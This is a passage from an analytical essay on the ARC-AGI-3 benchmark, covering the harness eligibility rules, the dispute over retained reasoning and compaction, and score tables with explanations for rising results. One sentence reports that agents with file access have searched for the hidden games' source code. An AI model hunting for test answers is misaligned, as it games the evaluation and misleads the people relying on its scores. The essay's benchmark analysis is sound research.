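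A score of 72.56% is well below the 95% to 100% that harnesses reach on the public games, but overfitting is only one possible reason. The hidden games may be harder, and offline entrants had weaker models, less computation and no chance to choose the best of many runs on each game. No one knows how much of the gap comes from overfitting.

The result is also the best evidence against the claim that purpose-built harnesses fail on new games. Every entrant designed software for the benchmark, which makes the entries domain-specific by the Foundation's definition. The best one still scored 72.56% on games its developers had never seen. GPT-6.2 Astra, a far more capable model than any that fits within the competition's limits, scored 70.3% on a different hidden set with the minimal official setup. The Foundation could fairly cite this in support of its rule, because if good software can make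 up for a much weaker model, a leaderboard that mixed harnesses would not show which model was better.

Tufa Labs described an earlier version of its system, The Duck, after winning a milestone prize in June. The Duck ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The software turned the game's state into Python variables, and the model played by writing short programs. The model could view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on a region. When the context filled up, the software dropped the oldest messages.

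The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. It credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see pictures. Tools of this kind probably contain their author's guesses about the games, and a wrong guess can hurt performance on a game that works differently. Similarly, the third-placed entry in June had optional features for generating several candidate actions and choosing between them, but its best run had them all switched off. Its developer also warned that scores on the public games were a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones.

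The Duck, the harness that did best on hidden games, had a code interpreter and little built-in strategy. This supports the Foundation's view that hand-written strategies are a poor route to general ability, but it doesn't support the ban on general tools, because The Duck relied heavily on running Python.

Fox and co-authors won first place out of 708 submissions in the competition's paper track for a harness that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. The Foundation values this kind of research, although the harness would not qualify for the official leaderboard.

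### Objections to the rule

Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that the Foundation didn't need to ban anything, because overfitted harnesses would do badly on the hidden games anyway. This is true of harnesses overfitted to specific games, since a list of solutions for ls20 is useless on a hidden game. The argument is weaker for harnesses that contain knowledge of the whole genre, such as the hint that most games have a step budget, because the same studio designed the hidden games under the same constraints.

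Hints that fit the entire benchmark are a concern if the score is meant to show how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of problem. They matter less if the goal is to find out whether a harness can play new ARC-AGI-3 games, since running it on the hidden games tests that directly.

The Foundation could run more harnesses on hidden games, as it already does with hidden puzzles from the first two versions. At Kepler's cost per game, running the 55 semi-private games would cost about $1,700, far less than the Foundation has spent on official runs. Security is a bigger obstacle, since agents with access to files have shown that they may look for the source code. Wu, whose own system has a perfect public score, wants the community leaderboard to base its headline results on hidden games and require replays and published records.

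A second complaint is that people no longer use models without a harness. A programmer who uses Claude or GPT for work normally lets it run code and keep files. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building commercial agents, reached 99.95% on the public games with Opus 5, using a log like the Duke team's. Its developers argue that scores without a harness understate what models can do. They are right for someone deciding what to automate, who would be badly misled by Opus 5's score of 40.7% without a harness.

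The Foundation replies that it is measuring progress towards general intelligence, and that a future AGI should be able to play these games without such help. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but people also cite the official scores as evidence of what current AI can and cannot do, and the minimal setup understates what it can do. On the day in March when Symbolica had a model finishing seven of the games, a reader of the official leaderboard would have thought that AI could hardly play them.

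Eligibility also depends on whether a tool is behind the company's API. A model could qualify for the official leaderboard if the company gave it a Python interpreter there for general use, but not if a customer attached the same interpreter. This is partly reasonable, because a company that builds a tool for all its customers probably didn't design it for ARC-AGI-3. But the Foundation has no way to check, and a tool that a customer uses for everything is just as general.

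In the discussion that lairv started, the user krackers made a simpler objection, that the paper never defined which harnesses were valid. The Foundation's own usage supports the objection. The Foundation said in its paper that official scores would use no harness, yet the official setup included a prompt and a rule for what the model could remember, including how much of its own earlier thinking it could keep. ARC Prize's developer documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, uses the word for the Foundation's own software for running models on the games. By September the Foundation was calling its minimal setup the Standard harness. A model can't play a game without some software in between, so the Foundation had been choosing a harness all along.

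## Memory between moves: the OpenAI dispute and the two official scores

GPT-5.6 Sol held the ARC-AGI-3 record for two weeks in July 2026 with a score of 7.8%. OpenAI thought this was suspiciously low for a test made of small puzzle games, since Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed by looking at the screen. OpenAI's staff blamed much of the low score on the official harness, which kept deleting what Sol had worked out.

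On July 29 the company published a rerun of the public games with two settings changed. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. Sol beat all six levels of one game in which no leading model had officially got past level 1.

### What Sol forgot

The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after each reply, so on the next move Sol could see only its earlier moves and the brief notes beside them.

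Suppose Sol is playing ls20, the symbol-matching game. Around move 30 it works out that one object rotates the symbol, that the symbol needs two more turns, and that there is energy left for about 20 moves. It then replies "ACTION1" with a few words about going up. On move 31 Sol has only the boards and those few words. It has to work out the rest again, and if it gets a different answer, it may abandon a good route.

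The first of the two settings, retained reasoning, keeps Sol's earlier thinking in the conversation. OpenAI noticed that Sol then spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

The other problem was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there is room for only 42 frames, and the human standard for finishing ls20 is 776 actions. By the middle of the game, a model would have lost the messages from level 1, which serves as the instructions. Any notes in the dropped messages were presumably lost too, unless the model had copied them into a later reply.

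Compaction, the second setting, replaces the old messages with a summary. Forty boards of bumping into objects might become a few lines about what each object does. Compaction also frees up space in the context, whereas under the old method the conversation stays close to its limit for the rest of the game. OpenAI says that a fuller context can slightly impair a model's performance. A summary can still leave out a detail that matters five levels later, a risk that the Duke team's complete log avoids.

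OpenAI gave no score for either setting alone, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the 25 extra points. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. This makes little difference for grids, because its models process each cell as one token, but ordinary prose takes fewer tokens than characters.

Both settings matched Sol's usual conditions. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, and it runs ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the same way. The official harness therefore tested Sol under conditions it had not been trained for. A person who had always relied on memory would also do badly at first if they suddenly had to work from brief notes, and their early results would be weak evidence of how fast they learn games.

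### Whether Sol had beaten Opus 5

Five days before OpenAI's post, Claude Opus 5 set the record with 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* ranked Sol's 38.3% above that score. OpenAI's post doesn't mention Opus 5, and the two scores aren't comparable because Sol's is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones.

Under the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was a little under 60% of its public score. If that ratio had held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. The ratio might not have held, but Opus 5 also led on the public games, where no estimate is needed. It scored 40.7% under the official setup, slightly more than Sol did with both settings on. Sol was also running at its highest reasoning level, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on the games only at High.

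It is less clear whether the official harness treated the two models equally. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether the Foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already had. If so, Opus 5 may have kept its reasoning between moves while Sol lost its own, which would account for some of the gap between 30.2% and 7.8%.

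The Decoder left this open, and the Foundation's testing policy doesn't say how it ran Claude in July. Indirect evidence suggests Claude's reasoning was probably not kept. The Foundation describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral, with only a model's notes carrying forward. A later Claude model, Fable 5.2, also gained about 16 points when it moved to a harness that preserves reasoning, which would be odd if its reasoning had already been kept. But that model came out in November, so its result doesn't show how Claude was run in July. Claude models may also have needed preserved reasoning less, since they already wrote much of their reasoning in their replies.

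### Two ideas of a fair test

The Foundation replied that official scores use one standardized approach, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. Its policy is to try to use exactly the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information, context, strategy or answers.

Chollet was more accommodating. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepted general API settings if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every user could use them. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. Chollet also said that the Foundation had "a lot of back and forth" with OpenAI before the July post about how to test its models, particularly about compaction.

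OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because someone has to choose the settings, and that the best settings are the ones customers use. This argument is convincing up to a point, but OpenAI had something to gain, since its post recommends its newer API over its older one. OpenAI also tested only its own model. The Foundation could reasonably reply that if every company chose its own settings, a higher score might reflect a better product rather than a better model.

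Both positions run into trouble when applied to particular cases. Human testers remembered their reasoning between moves, so a tester who realized on move 10 that yellow things refill energy still knew it on move 11. Retained reasoning gives a model the same continuity without outside hints, because the model produced all of it while playing. The Foundation's own principle of equal treatment therefore seems to favour OpenAI here. Models have some advantages over human memory, such as rereading the exact colour of a cell from 30 moves ago, but that is a poor reason to take away a different kind of memory that people have.

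The Foundation's better argument is that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to cope with this. The argument doesn't depend on copying human conditions, and it is probably right. A clever person with severe amnesia and a good notebook could presumably finish many of these games.

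But then the score partly measures note-taking, and models may differ at note-taking for reasons unrelated to how well they learn. For example, deleting the private reasoning probably lowered the scores of the spring's GPT models more than Claude's, because the GPT models often replied with only an action.

Under Chollet's rule, if only one company sold compaction, its model could use the feature because every customer could, while its rivals played without it. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" of this kind but thought it acceptable if the Foundation clearly reported settings and costs. This seems fine for customers, since anyone who buys the model can use the feature. But a researcher would find it harder to compare how well two models learn, because the winner might just have a better summarizer.

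The rule could also allow far more than memory. A company could sell all its API users a general tool that writes simulations and searches them for plans. That tool might meet both of Chollet's conditions while doing much of what a harness like Schema does. It would also be hard to prove that the company hadn't tuned its tool or its compaction on similar games. The Foundation later set a narrower limit. Its second harness covers context management, and its policy leaves code execution off unless the Foundation declares otherwise.

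When a model's reasoning is retained, its next move can also depend on hundreds of moves' worth of reasoning that the tester can't read. That makes a win harder to explain, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the score, because the Foundation records the moves and the game software determines whether they win.

Retaining a model's reasoning may also make it harder to keep the hidden games secret. In OpenAI's API, a developer can retain the reasoning by sending the ID of the previous response. This suggests that OpenAI's servers store the conversation at least while the game lasts, but the Foundation requires companies to retain no data from its tests. OpenAI could still be meeting that requirement, for instance if the Foundation passes the hidden reasoning back and forth itself, but the Foundation doesn't explain the arrangement in its policy.

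### The September settlement

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published two sets of scores and said it would report both from then on. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the context features its developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

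These are Astra's results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
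| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

OpenAI had been right that memory mattered. The Foundation ran the test itself on hidden games, and the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score at every level of effort, by 36 points at max effort and 80 at low effort. It also cut the cost at every level, by between a third and 60%.

ARC Prize found that runs with the Provider Adapter were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens than runs with the Standard harness. Those figures cover only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. Six effort levels on 80 games would make 480 combinations, so these are probably the easier third. The figures leave out the runs in which Astra failed with the Standard harness, where it may have wasted more tokens.

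### Why effort hardly mattered any more

With the Standard harness, Astra's score more than tripled from low to max effort. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores fall between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the highest is not at max effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness at max effort.

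The likely reason is that Astra spent much of its extra thinking under the Standard harness reconstructing things it had already worked out. Thinking hard on every move helps a great deal when a model has to understand the game afresh each time. A model that can keep its conclusions needs to work out a rule only once, and it can do so gradually, with a little thought on each of several hundred moves.

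The costs fit this explanation fairly well. With the Provider Adapter, each step up in effort made the run cheaper. Presumably a model that thinks more makes fewer moves, so it has to read through the conversation fewer times.

This doesn't show that thinking hard is useless in games like these. One semi-private game is worth 1.8 percentage points, so the gap between the score at "none" and the best score is less than two games, and each score comes from a single run. Astra was already so close to 100% that more effort could improve almost nothing, though it might matter again on harder games.

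The "none" row also doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that retained reasoning produced most of the gain. With reasoning set to "none", Astra should have had no private thinking to retain, but the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may account for much of that increase, by saving what Astra had learned and written in its replies earlier in the game. Or the setting might not switch off hidden reasoning completely. Running the model with one feature at a time would help settle this, but ARC Prize's table has no such runs.

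### How much of the rise came from the model

After Astra's launch, a comparison of its 99.9% score with Sol's 7.8% spread widely. TNW admits that it also published this comparison, without mentioning that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement in eight weeks.

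Going from Sol with the Standard harness to Astra with the Provider Adapter, both at max effort, raises the score by about 91 points, from 7.8% to 98.6%. One way to divide this gain between the model and the memory settings is to change the model first, which adds 55 points, and then the memory settings, which add 36.

If the settings change first, the split between settings and model depends on what Sol would have scored on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. If it had matched its public score of 38.3%, the settings would account for about 31 points and the model for 60. If it had scored 22%, in line with the ratio between its earlier public and semi-private scores, the settings would account for 14 points and the model for about 77.

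In all three calculations, the better model accounts for more than half of the rise. But memory doesn't add the same number of points to every score, because it helps only if the model has learned something useful to remember.

TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This is only partly right, because a customer can buy nearly everything that produced the score. As TNW itself says, the Provider Adapter uses documented API features that any developer can call. The objection is stronger against treating 99.9% as a measurement of the model alone.

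### Fable 5.2 leads on one score and Astra on the other

Three later models have published scores for both harnesses. The Standard scores below come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, and the first version of Astra is there for comparison:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
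| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 beats both versions of Astra with the Standard harness and loses to both with the Provider Adapter. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore each truthfully claim to have the best model on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Argon is last on both scores, but with the Provider Adapter it is only about 0.2 points behind Fable.

Another run could easily produce a different order on the Provider Adapter, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable by only 2.3 points, or slightly more than one game out of 55. All four models score too close to the maximum for this version of the test to separate them, and it has been saturated since the day the Foundation first published a score for it.

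The Standard harness still separates the models. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points, or about six games, though it is less clear what that lead means. Argon and Fable score almost equally well with their own companies' memory features but are 31 points apart when they must rely on their notes. Much of that gap probably reflects how well they cope with forgetting rather than how well they learn games. Fable may also be the better learner, because two models that score 97% on these games could still differ greatly on harder ones.

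The relevant score for someone choosing a model for a long task depends on the software they will run it in. A company using the provider's memory features would find almost no difference between the models' scores here. A company whose own software discards a model's reasoning, perhaps because it has to work with several providers, has good reason to look at the Standard column.

Anyone using the Foundation's scores has to find out which harness produced them. The Foundation promised to label each score clearly, but ARC Prize's Results page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that doesn't name the harness. It lists Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and Argon at 97.46% in October, but Opus 5 used the Standard harness and Argon used the Provider Adapter. Argon's listed score is more than three times Opus 5's, though Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness. The column also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at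 72.44%, and the page doesn't show which harness it used.

### A $10,000 cap and a $49,791 run

All 12 of Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in the Foundation's policy, although a note on the ARC Prize leaderboard says it shows only systems that cost less than that to run. Together the runs cost about $358,500 at retail prices, which the Foundation uses to calculate its costs. It may have paid less in cash, since its policy allows it to accept API credits from AI companies.

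When Opus 4.8 slightly exceeded the limit in June, ARC Prize had announced a firm maximum for each game. A $10,000 limit spread evenly over 55 games would allow about $182 a game. Astra's runs averaged between $315 and $905, so the maximum must have been far higher than that. The simplest explanation is that the Foundation stopped applying the old cap to ARC-AGI-3 and never updated the policy.

The actual limit affects the scores as well as the budget. A strict limit would hurt the Standard harness more, because a model that keeps working out the same things reaches it sooner. Stopping every run at $10,000 would have cut off Astra's max runs after about 58% of their spending with the Provider Adapter and about 38% with the Standard harness.

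## Why each version was solved: three explanations

Each version of the benchmark has lasted a shorter time than the one before. This table shows how long it took from release until a model scored 85%, and then 95%, on hidden puzzles or games in the Foundation's tests:

| Version | Released | Time to 85% | Time to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5 years (o3-preview) | About 6 years |
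| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 13 months (GPT-5.5) | 17 months (GPT-6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 5 months (GPT-6 Astra) | 5 months (GPT-6 Astra) |

The ARC-AGI-3 row is for the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, no model had passed 85% by November.

For most of ARC-AGI-1's first five years, no one had built reasoning models. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that OpenAI's models took four of those years to get from 0% to 5%. By the time the other two versions came out, every leading company had reasoning models and was improving them quickly, so the shorter times to solve those versions don't show that they were easier.

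There are three main explanations for why the scores rose. Models may have become better at reasoning in general, they may have practised on similar puzzles, or the tests may have targeted weaknesses that were easy to fix. All three could be true at once, so the question is how much each contributed.

### Better reasoning

If models have become better at reasoning in general, they should be able to solve unpublished puzzles. They do solve them, because the official scores come from hidden sets, and this rules out memorized answers. For the first two versions it rules out little else, because the hidden puzzles are the same kind as the public ones. The Foundation deliberately made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public games, so success on those is better evidence of general reasoning.

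Models should also have improved in other fields over the same months, and they did. Chollet and colleagues list a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in that year's ICPC programming contest. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of hacking ability. Willison reports scores of 100% against 78.5% on ExploitBench and 42.4% against 30.3% on ExploitGym.

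But if one general ability were behind all this, models with similar scores on one reasoning test should get similar scores on another, and often they don't. An anonymous web page, *arc agi 3 explainer*, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 around the time it was scoring 0.4% on the new games. The mismatch has lasted, as these results from ARC Prize show:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
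|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

These two models are almost level on the grid puzzles, but one scores 28 times as much as the other on the games. Some of that difference may come from the harness, which the page doesn't identify. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 80 points lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter, but its best scores with the two were only 37 points apart. A 37-point drop would still leave Sonnet with about 35%. The steep scoring rule also exaggerates the difference, because a model that gets stuck on level 2 of every game scores almost nothing. Even so, it is hard to believe that these two models have about the same general reasoning ability and that both kinds of test measure it.

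The Foundation explains this unevenness by arguing that AI reasoning depends on knowledge. According to Chollet and colleagues, a reasoning model can reliably do a field's tasks if it has learned enough about the field and the tasks provide feedback on whether an answer is right. Grid puzzles meet both conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this dependence strange, because "human reasoning capability is *not* bound by domain knowledge".

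That contrast with people seems overdrawn. A good mechanic reasons much better about engines than about contracts. But people can usually make a start on unfamiliar problems. The average tester scored 48% on the games, by OpenAI's estimate, while the best models at the time scored under 1%.

### Practice on similar puzzles

If reasoning depends on familiarity, a company can raise a score by making its model familiar with the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this without ever seeing the hidden set:

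1. A model invents new puzzles of the same type. Starting from the puzzle with falling cells, it might invent one in which cells float upwards, and another in which they slide left until they hit a grey bar.
2. The model tries to solve the new puzzles, writing out its reasoning.
3. Software checks the answers and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
4. The company trains the model on that reasoning, then repeats the process with the improved model.

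Puzzles take little work to invent if each one is a small program that produces its own answers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator, built for research, that makes such puzzles by combining a scene, a rule for selecting objects and an action to perform on them. The scene might be a yellow rectangle with red dots around it. "Select whatever is inside the rectangle" and "turn it green" make one puzzle, and replacing "inside" with "above" makes another. With 50 options for each of the three parts, there would be up to 125,000 combinations, though some wouldn't make sense.

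The Foundation says this process can produce millions of tasks. A hidden puzzle will then probably resemble several that the model was trained on, so the model has much less to work out.

A side experiment by Mondorf and colleagues shows that extra examples can greatly raise the score of a system with little general ability. They trained VARC, a network with 18 million parameters, from scratch on 1,600 new puzzles. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three examples of each puzzle and 77.4% with 24, a higher score than any of the eight reasoning models they tested. This is an extreme case because the extra examples showed the same rules VARC would be tested on, whereas a company practising for the hidden set could only hope to cover similar rules.

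The Foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of practice with the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally", as it wrote in December 2025. Its published evidence is a fragment of reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had received only grids of digits, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but both pairings match ARC's own colour scheme.

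That can hardly be a coincidence, since few people would pick magenta for 6. But it shows only that Gemini 3 had learned the format. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with a lot of code for displaying them in colour, so a model could learn the scheme from ordinary web text without being trained on synthetic puzzles. The Foundation says it can't tell how much the familiarity helped.

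AI companies have also disclosed some training on ARC puzzles, though not on millions of similar ones. OpenAI said it trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which its staff described as a tiny fraction of the training data. Beger and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 training data too, and they think other companies' models have probably had similar exposure.

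The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) goes further and says that labs are tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic. It gives no direct evidence and relies mainly on incentives such as the prize money. The prize is a poor example because the competition's rules exclude models that run only through an API. Publicity is a more plausible motive, since all four leading labs had begun to report ARC-AGI scores.

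ARC Prize monitors the difference between public and hidden scores, but this would not show whether a model had practised on a million similar tasks, because that practice would prepare it equally well for both sets.

### What happens when the puzzles change

A better check is to change something about the puzzles that shouldn't matter. Beger and colleagues tried this in a small preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 3 became an at sign and so on. The rules stayed the same. They ran the public evaluation puzzles twice each way:

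| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and about a third on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted the model to the digits.

They may be right, but digits are so common in training data that models probably handle any grid of digits better than a grid of punctuation marks. Zero also suggests an empty cell, which an exclamation mark doesn't. Changing which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would break ARC's colour scheme but keep the grid numerical.

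The experiment also can't detect practice on the rules, because a model that had learned thousands of rules from practice puzzles could still apply many of them to a grid of symbols. So the loss of a sixth on ARC-AGI-1 may overstate how much the model depends on familiar notation, and it is almost no evidence of how much the model depends on familiar rules.

Testing whether models succeed because they already know the rules requires new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues generated theirs around the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC, the set of easier puzzles that has been public since 2023. Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Prior exposure to the old set could explain the drop, but the new puzzles may just be harder. For example, the answer to a counting puzzle in the old set is usually a separate bar, while in the new set it is coloured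 stripes drawn over the original grid. Separating the two causes would require scores from people on both sets.

Beger and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *PotARCin*, which included 50 new handmade puzzles. In one test, the models had to spot wrong answers that people had produced. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of the wrong answers to the public puzzles and 47% of those to the new ones. This gap is weaker evidence that it knew the public puzzles than it looks, because the wrong answers to the new puzzles included some that the puzzle's author had designed as traps, while many of those to the public puzzles were probably obvious mistakes.

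### Shortcuts or slips

Practice could also teach a model shortcuts that produce the right grid without the intended rule. The earlier of Beger's two studies found that o3's correct grids came from such shortcuts much more often than people's did. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of both studies, sits on the academic panel that reviews the Foundation's methods.

In one puzzle from that study, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and delete the first two. This worked on all the examples but failed on the test. Across the puzzles, people's rules more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

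A model that relies on a shortcut should solve some of a puzzle's test grids and fail others. Mondorf and colleagues tested for this by giving each new puzzle ten test grids, whereas official ARC tasks usually have one or two. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. If it had learned each rule either perfectly or not at all, the two figures would have been the same.

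Shortcuts are one possible reason, and errors in applying a correct rule are another. A model that found every rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten grids right for only 35% of the puzzles. *PotARCin* reports some evidence of such errors. When a model had written a correct program for a rule and then got another question about that rule wrong, its wrong answer matched its program only 21% of the time, so in most of these cases the model had found the rule but failed to follow it.

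Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of different puzzles. They compared each puzzle with two others, one that used the same operation (such as moving an object) and one that didn't. In the best layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the puzzle with the same operation was closer 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the model seems to have some representation of "moving" or "recolouring" that carries over from puzzle to puzzle.

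VARC showed the same pattern more strongly, at 86%, although it had trained only on these puzzles and solved fewer than one grid in five in that experiment. A network can evidently learn a shared notion of "moving" from practice on grids alone, so the pattern need not be a sign of general reasoning. Mondorf and colleagues also haven't shown that either model uses these notions to find its answers.

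All of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026. They make it likely that familiarity with the format raised the scores on the first two versions. They don't show that such training explains most of the scores, because GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never been trained on.

### Practice and the games

The same kind of practice is possible for ARC-AGI-3. A company would need programs that generate games, which takes more work than generating grids, but the software can easily check whether a model has won. The rules for the official leaderboard are meant to exclude such practice, but the Foundation can't inspect a company's training data, so it largely has to trust the companies.

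Studies of the public games can't settle whether this has happened. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' codes from the models, but warns that a model might still recognize a game from how it looks or behaves. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after the games.

The hidden games are more informative. A developer who built lookalikes of the 25 public games would miss many of the mechanics in the hidden ones, so practice should help less than it did with the grid puzzles. Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games is low, but it is 18 times GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI's training data for Sol ended before the games came out, apart from the few in the 2025 preview, so Sol can't have learned much of what earned it that 7.8% from copies of the released games.

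The later jump to Astra is harder to judge. By then OpenAI had had five months to study the format, and it had shown in July that it cared about the score. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Chollet had used almost the same words about o3. ARC Prize may be right, but its post on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

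Models can still win a game's first level with a false theory, much as they can solve a grid puzzle with a shortcut. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that beat level 1 of the game wa30 by using a false theory of "pushable boxes", then applied the same theory to level 2 and failed. Later levels often change the rules and count for more of the score, so a high score on the games is less likely to come from shortcuts than a high score on single grids.

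### Tests aimed at current weaknesses

The third explanation is the way the ARC Prize Foundation makes its tests. It describes its method as a loop in which it keeps rebuilding the benchmark around tasks that are still easy for people and hard for AI. If some of the weaknesses these tasks expose are superficial, developers will fix them soon after a launch, and scores will rise sharply without much change in reasoning.

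Some of the rise could happen even without any change to the models, because their results vary between runs. GPT-5.4 took the full set of five *PotARCin* tests on 400 puzzles twice. On the first run it passed 185 puzzles and failed 215. On the second run it passed 42 of those 215. If a benchmark had consisted only of the puzzles GPT-5.4 failed on the first run, the model's score would have risen from 0% to about 20% on the second.

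The Foundation selected its puzzles less directly than this. It designed them around the weaknesses of reasoning models, but it doesn't report dropping individual puzzles because a current model had solved them. Luck should therefore have a much smaller effect than in this example.

Fixable faults probably matter more. Wang and colleagues found one such fault, misread images, though it can't explain low official scores on text grids. The best-documented fault in ARC-AGI-3 is the lost memory that OpenAI complained about in July.

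NVIDIA's harness, which raised Sol's public score from 13.3% to 85.1%, included a searchable memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that agents searched this memory more often in games where they beat more levels, with a correlation of 0.52. This fits the idea that memory was the bottleneck, but agents that beat more levels also have more useful information to look up.

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge called Sol's official score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. Much of the low score was due to the setup. If the same model can score 13% or 85% depending on its software, the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 can't have measured reasoning alone.

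The Foundation drew a different lesson from an early case of this kind, in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at the game tr87 with the Duke team's harness. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as proof that the models could read the grids well enough but lacked strategy. However, the harness let the model examine the boards with Python code, so the model may have relied partly on code to read them.

Some of the faults were clearly limits in reasoning. In the 160 spring recordings that ARC Prize studied, Opus 4.7 wrote much of its thinking in its replies, which the harness kept. It still held on to false theories after the game had contradicted them, and it worked out what a control did but not what it was for. More memory wouldn't have been enough to fix these faults, and a complete record of a false theory may even make the theory harder to drop.

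A fault can also matter even if it is easy to fix. In spring 2026, a model that forgot its conclusions after every move couldn't have done a long job in the same conditions, whatever made it forget. Fixing memory improves a model on all long tasks, while fixing how it reads digit grids improves little besides its ARC scores.

Selection better explains how fast scores rose than how high they rose. If the Foundation had picked puzzles on which models did unusually badly, fixing that weakness would only bring models back to their ordinary level on puzzles of that kind. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average tester gets between 50% and 60%. To score that far above the average tester, models had to become very good at these puzzles, through better reasoning, practice or both.

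### Which explanation fits which version

For ARC-AGI-1, better reasoning explains the breakthrough. Scores jumped when companies began to train models to reason at length, and the same models improved at mathematics and programming. The public puzzles in o3-preview's training presumably helped too, though it is unknown how much. Selection had little to do with it, because Chollet made the puzzles years before these models existed. Practice may have mattered more in the rise from o3's scores to 98.5%, since by then the format had been public for years and companies had begun to advertise their results.

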